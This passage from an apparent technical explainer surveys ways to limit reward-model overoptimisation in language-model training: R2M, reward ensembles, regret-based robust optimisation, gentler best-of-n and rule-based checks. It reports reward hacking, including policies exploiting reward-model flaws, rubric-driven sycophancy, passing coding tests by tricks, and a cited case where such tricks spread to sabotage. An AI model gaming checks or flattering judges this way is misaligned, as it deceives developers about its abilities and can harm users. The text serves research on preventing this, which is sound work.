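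The benefit may be smaller for a developer with plenty of data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so the first round here was easy to improve on. Real labellers would also add noise and cost money every round. Best-of-n has less need of repeated rounds because its language model stays fixed, so comparisons of its responses don't go out of date in the same way.

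### A reward model that follows the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. R2M gives the reward model both the text of a response and the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes that response. After every policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new preference pair and uses these pairs to adjust a small part of the reward model, leaving the rest frozen. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

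The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy trained with RLOO. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge the answers and corrects for their length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Reward model given further training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% |
| Only the reward model's scoring layer updated during training | 31.0% |
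| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the hidden states | 25.4% |

The result with noise suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. R2M added little overhead to training.

It's less clear that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Its preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if the model overrates flattery, training on the new pairs will teach it to keep overrating it. Widening the gaps between scores also increases the reward variance, which by Razin and colleagues' theorem can speed up training whether or not the reward is harder to exploit. The higher win rates show that R2M produces better policies after a fixed amount of training. To test whether its reward withstands more optimisation, an experiment would have to train until quality peaked, both with and without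 R2M, and compare the peaks.

### Allowing for errors in the reward

A developer can also accept that the reward model has errors and train the policy more cautiously. For example, they can train several reward models that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their data. The models' scores should be close on responses similar to their training data and differ more on unusual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies such *ensembles* as an alternative to a single larger reward model, which a developer can't always train.

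Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an odd one 1.0, 2.4 and 3.5. Averaging selects the odd answer, 2.3 against 2.0. Using the lowest score selects the ordinary answer, 1.9 against 1.0, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, 2.00 against 1.78. None of these rules helps if all three models overrate the same answer, which is likely when their shared training data contains a bias, such as a preference for length.

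Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better and nearly matched a single model trained on all the data. An ensemble also multiplies the memory and computation needed for scoring, but averaging the models' weights into a single model avoids this.

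*Robust optimisation* takes the caution further. It considers every reward function within some distance δ of the learned one and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They minimise the worst-case *regret* instead, the gap between the chosen policy and the policy that would have been best under the same reward function. If δ limits the total change in the scores for one prompt, the two methods maximise

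worst-case reward: average reward − δ × (highest probability of any response)

worst-case regret: average reward − highest value of [r(y) − δ × policy(y)]

For the three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and δ = 2, the first rule gives B and C 50% each. This avoids relying on one response but doesn't account for C ranking above B. The second rule gives B 25% and C 75%. If the reward model is right, the average reward is 1.50 under the first rule and 1.75 under the second. Neither rule includes a KL penalty.

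In practice, a program can't list every response, so the researchers add an estimated bonus to the rewards in GRPO and let δ grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard and no explicit KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold score, measured as improvement over the starting model, and its proxy score at that point.

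| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, disagreement subtracted | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, averaged | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Ordinary PPO and GRPO beat both ensembles and standard robust optimisation, so a method designed to prevent overoptimisation can easily do more harm than good. The regret method's lead over GRPO is modest, and its gold score also fell once the policy had moved far enough. A simpler variant with a fixed δ and a cruder bonus peaked at 1.17, below PPO. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to choose δ and other settings. A developer without one would need human judgements instead.

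### Gentler selection for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the simplest safeguard is a smaller n. In Gans's example, best-of-4 improves on a single sample, while best-of-64 does worse than one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a way to find the best n from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. As before, let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given one. The average true reward changes with n at the rate

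average of true reward × (1/n + ln u)

over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, so this rate is the covariance between the true reward and ln u. The developer should therefore stop raising n when, among the responses already being selected, a higher proxy score no longer goes with better quality.

The true reward can have more than one peak or trough as n rises, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that rules this out for any true reward. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 74th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.97th and 99.99th. The chance of a good answer is then 37% at n = 5, 2% at n = 100 and 38% at n = 5,000. There is a single peak if quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. A developer should still test several widely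 spaced values of n.

Another safeguard is soft best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. In Gans's example, with many samples and λ = 0.03, it approaches the trained optimum's acceptability of 0.86, slightly above the best that ordinary best-of-n can do. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and experiments that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. However, soft best-of-n adds a second setting to tune. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this with *best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average and then takes the best. Without any training, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy with the same average proxy reward, but the developer still has to choose how far to optimise.

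Huang and colleagues, who had shown that best-of-n can be far from optimal when the reward model has errors, proposed a more pessimistic rule. As Aminian and colleagues describe it, the rule replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence:

χ²(policy, reference) = the sum over all responses y of policy(y)² / reference(y) − 1

A χ² penalty discourages rare responses much more strongly than a KL penalty does. Always giving a response that the reference model writes one time in 50 results in a KL divergence of 3.9 nats but a χ² divergence of 49. For a response that it writes one time in a million, the figures are 13.8 and about a million. With a penalty of β/2 times χ², the best policy multiplies each reference probability by (r − c)/β, where r is the response's score, or by zero if r is below the threshold c. Above that threshold, a response's probability grows linearly with its score instead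 of exponentially, so a few overrated answers can't dominate as easily.

Huang and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal in their setting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that it is too conservative in practice because it also blocks better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper's method estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each response, subtracts this from the score, and picks the response with the highest adjusted score. In the paper's experiments, results kept improving as n grew. The method depends on recognising unfamiliar responses, so it offers little protection when the reward model scores an ordinary response wrongly and the estimated uncertainty is low.

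### Checks and rubrics in place of a learned reward

Developers can remove the learned reward when a program can check the answer. Among recent developers, Mellum 2's team used only such checks, Rufus-Air's team kept a learned reward model, and OpenAI combined several kinds of signal for GPT-4o.

Scores on RewardBench 2 suggest why combining a reward model with programmatic checks is attractive. The leading reward model picked the right response for 98.4% of prompts that tested whether an answer stayed on topic, but for only 66.3% of those with a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter u. A short program can check that instruction perfectly, but it would also accept a useless answer with no u. Malik and colleagues therefore had to confirm by hand that responses that followed such instructions were also good. They also checked every maths problem by hand, because programs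 often fail to extract the final answer correctly.

A program can't check the answers to most requests for advice, explanation or a story. For these, a developer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. Malik and colleagues used rubrics to decide whether a response to a sensitive request should have complied or refused. A rubric makes the standard explicit and lets the developer change it without collecting new comparisons. But the judge is still a learned model, and the policy can exploit its mistakes or whatever the rubric leaves out. The criteria themselves can also cause problems. Meta's researchers found that rubrics emphasising empathy and supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement.

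Checks fail differently from learned scores. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly 10% of the time and passes the tests by a trick 1% of the time. About 91% of the passing programs will be correct, however strong the optimisation, and best-of-n gives the same share. If the model solves a harder problem only 0.1% of the time and still passes by a trick 1% of the time, about 91% of the passing programs will be tricks.

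A faulty check therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which are also the ones on which developers most want improvement. With best-of-n, the damage stays on those problems. A trained policy uses the same weights for every problem, so it can apply a trick learned on hard problems to easy ones that it could have solved honestly. Anthropic's experiment with faulty coding tests showed that the effects can spread further, to sabotage and cooperation with harmful users. Stricter tests let fewer tricks pass. Removing problems that the model almost never solves honestly reduces the reward for finding tricks, but it also removes the hardest part of the training data.
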